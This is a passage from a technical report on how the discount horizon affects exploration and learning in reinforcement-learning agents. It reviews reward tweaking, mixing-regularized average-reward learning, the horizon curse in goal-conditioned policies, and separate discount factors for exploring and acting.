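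The experiment doesn't show that a mixture of horizons makes an agent explore, because the researchers reset the share of random actions to 100% at every change of task and then let it decay to 5%. The agent therefore got a new period of exploration when it needed one, whatever weights it had learned. In a real deployment, there may be no signal that the task has changed.

### Changing the reward

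In *Reward Tweaking*, Tessler and Mannor (2020) keep γ low and change the reward to compensate. They first trained agents with different values of γ on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Episodes lasted up to 1,000 steps, but performance peaked at γ ≈ 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps. Agents with a lower γ were too short-sighted, while raising γ further made learning unstable and reduced performance.

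In principle, a replacement reward can cancel the discount completely. Multiplying the reward at step t by 1/γᵗ would do this, but at γ = 0.99 the reward at step 1,000 would be about 23,000 times its original size, bringing back the noise that discounting suppresses. A less extreme method adds 1−γ times the next state's value to each reward, which restores the part of that value that discounting removes. The agent then gets credit immediately for reaching a promising state.

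The values are unknown at first, so Tessler and Mannor learn the new reward from comparisons. They train a network on pairs of recorded stretches of behaviour so that the stretch with more true reward also has the higher discounted total of new reward. At γ = 0.99, this raised the average Hopper score from about 3,200 to about 3,400. It also helped at lower values of γ, although results varied more between runs as γ fell. It did not remove the instability above 0.99. At every value of γ, it needed much more computing time.

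Reward tweaking deals with planning failures. It can make a short-sighted agent prefer a trip to the far site if the agent's records include successful trips there. If the records include no trips there, the network has nothing to compare, and the new reward gives the agent no reason to go.

### Learning without a discount

Average-reward methods remove the discount. They estimate the long-run reward per step and how much better or worse than average each action is. But without discounting to shrink the errors, convergence depends on how quickly the environment "mixes", meaning how soon the agent's position stops depending on where it started.

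*Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the designer already has a reference policy that moves around the environment well, even if it earns little. The agent is penalised for departing from this policy. With a suitable penalty, the agent's probability of taking any action is at least some fraction c of the reference policy's probability of taking it.

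Suppose that after m steps of the reference policy, a share β of the probability of being in each place no longer depends on the starting point. Then m rounds of exact updates shrink the error by a factor of at least

1 − βcᵐ⁻¹.

With β = 0.5 and m = 10, this guarantees a reduction of 19% if c = 0.9 but only 0.1% if c = 0.5. The agent learns faster the more closely it has to follow the reference policy. But the penalty also introduces bias, because it keeps the agent away from the policy with the highest reward.

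The same fraction c ensures that the agent keeps visiting every state and trying every action. Roger and colleagues report that a well-mixing reference policy improved both convergence and exploration in their simulations, and helped most in environments with severe bottlenecks. This exploration comes from the reference policy, not from the longer horizon. A reference policy that wandered at random near home would take thousands of steps to reach the far site, so the guarantee would be very weak there. The analysis also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover environments where mistakes can be irreversible.

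### When distant goals weaken nearby skills

A longer training horizon can also make an agent worse at short tasks. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (Zhou, Dong and Kao, 2026) studies agents that must reach a given goal, such as an arrangement of blocks. Such agents often learn from recordings. Training picks a moment in a recording, treats some later state as the goal, and teaches the agent to take the action recorded at that moment.

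Zhou and colleagues varied how far ahead these goals lay. At test time, a perfect planner broke each task into nearby subgoals, so every agent had to complete the same short steps. Agents that imitated the recordings were much worse at these steps if they had trained on distant goals. Agents trained by reinforcement learning showed a smaller decline, and its size depended on the algorithm.

A distant goal often reveals little about the next action. Suppose a robot has to move three blocks, and its training recordings contain all six possible orders equally often. The robot can't tell from the final arrangement which block to move first, but it can from an arrangement that differs from the current one by a single block. An agent trained mostly on distant goals therefore learns to pay less attention to the goal, even when the goal is nearby.

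Their remedy uses an agent trained on nearby goals as a teacher. The long-horizon agent learns to match the teacher's actions and how strongly those actions respond to changes in the current state. Adding the matching of these responses to an existing method raised success from 4% to 30% on a three-block task and from 40% to 57% on a two-block task, but required considerable extra computation.

All the training data were fixed recordings, so the experiments don't measure exploration. They are still indirectly relevant to it, because an agent that can no longer reach nearby places will also find it harder to reach distant ones, where there may be something to learn.

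### One horizon for acting and another for exploring

A designer could also use one discount factor to choose between known policies and another to decide what to explore. There is some evidence that this helps, but only when exploration has the shorter horizon. Random network distillation did best with a higher discount factor for the game's reward than for the exploration bonus, and in Agent57 the policies with the largest exploration bonuses had the lowest discount factors.

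To address the failures in this report, designers need the opposite arrangement, with a moderate γ for acting on uncertain estimates and a higher one for judging whether information is worth gathering. Suppose the far-site agent normally uses γ = 0.985 but decides whether to explore with γ = 0.995. It then sets out for the site. If the site is good, the agent's normal γ is high enough for it to stay there and to walk back after a reset.

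The agent has to keep to its decision for 25 steps, though. If it went back to its normal γ of 0.985 after the first step, it would turn round. After 25 steps, the site is close enough, and home far enough behind, for the agent to carry on at its normal γ. The normal γ still has to be above 0.9772, or the agent won't return to the site after a reset.

First-Explore, which uses separate policies for exploring and exploiting, provides the closest experimental support. But the two policies differ in their training objectives across attempts, not in their discount factors, so the results can't show how much longer the exploring horizon should be.
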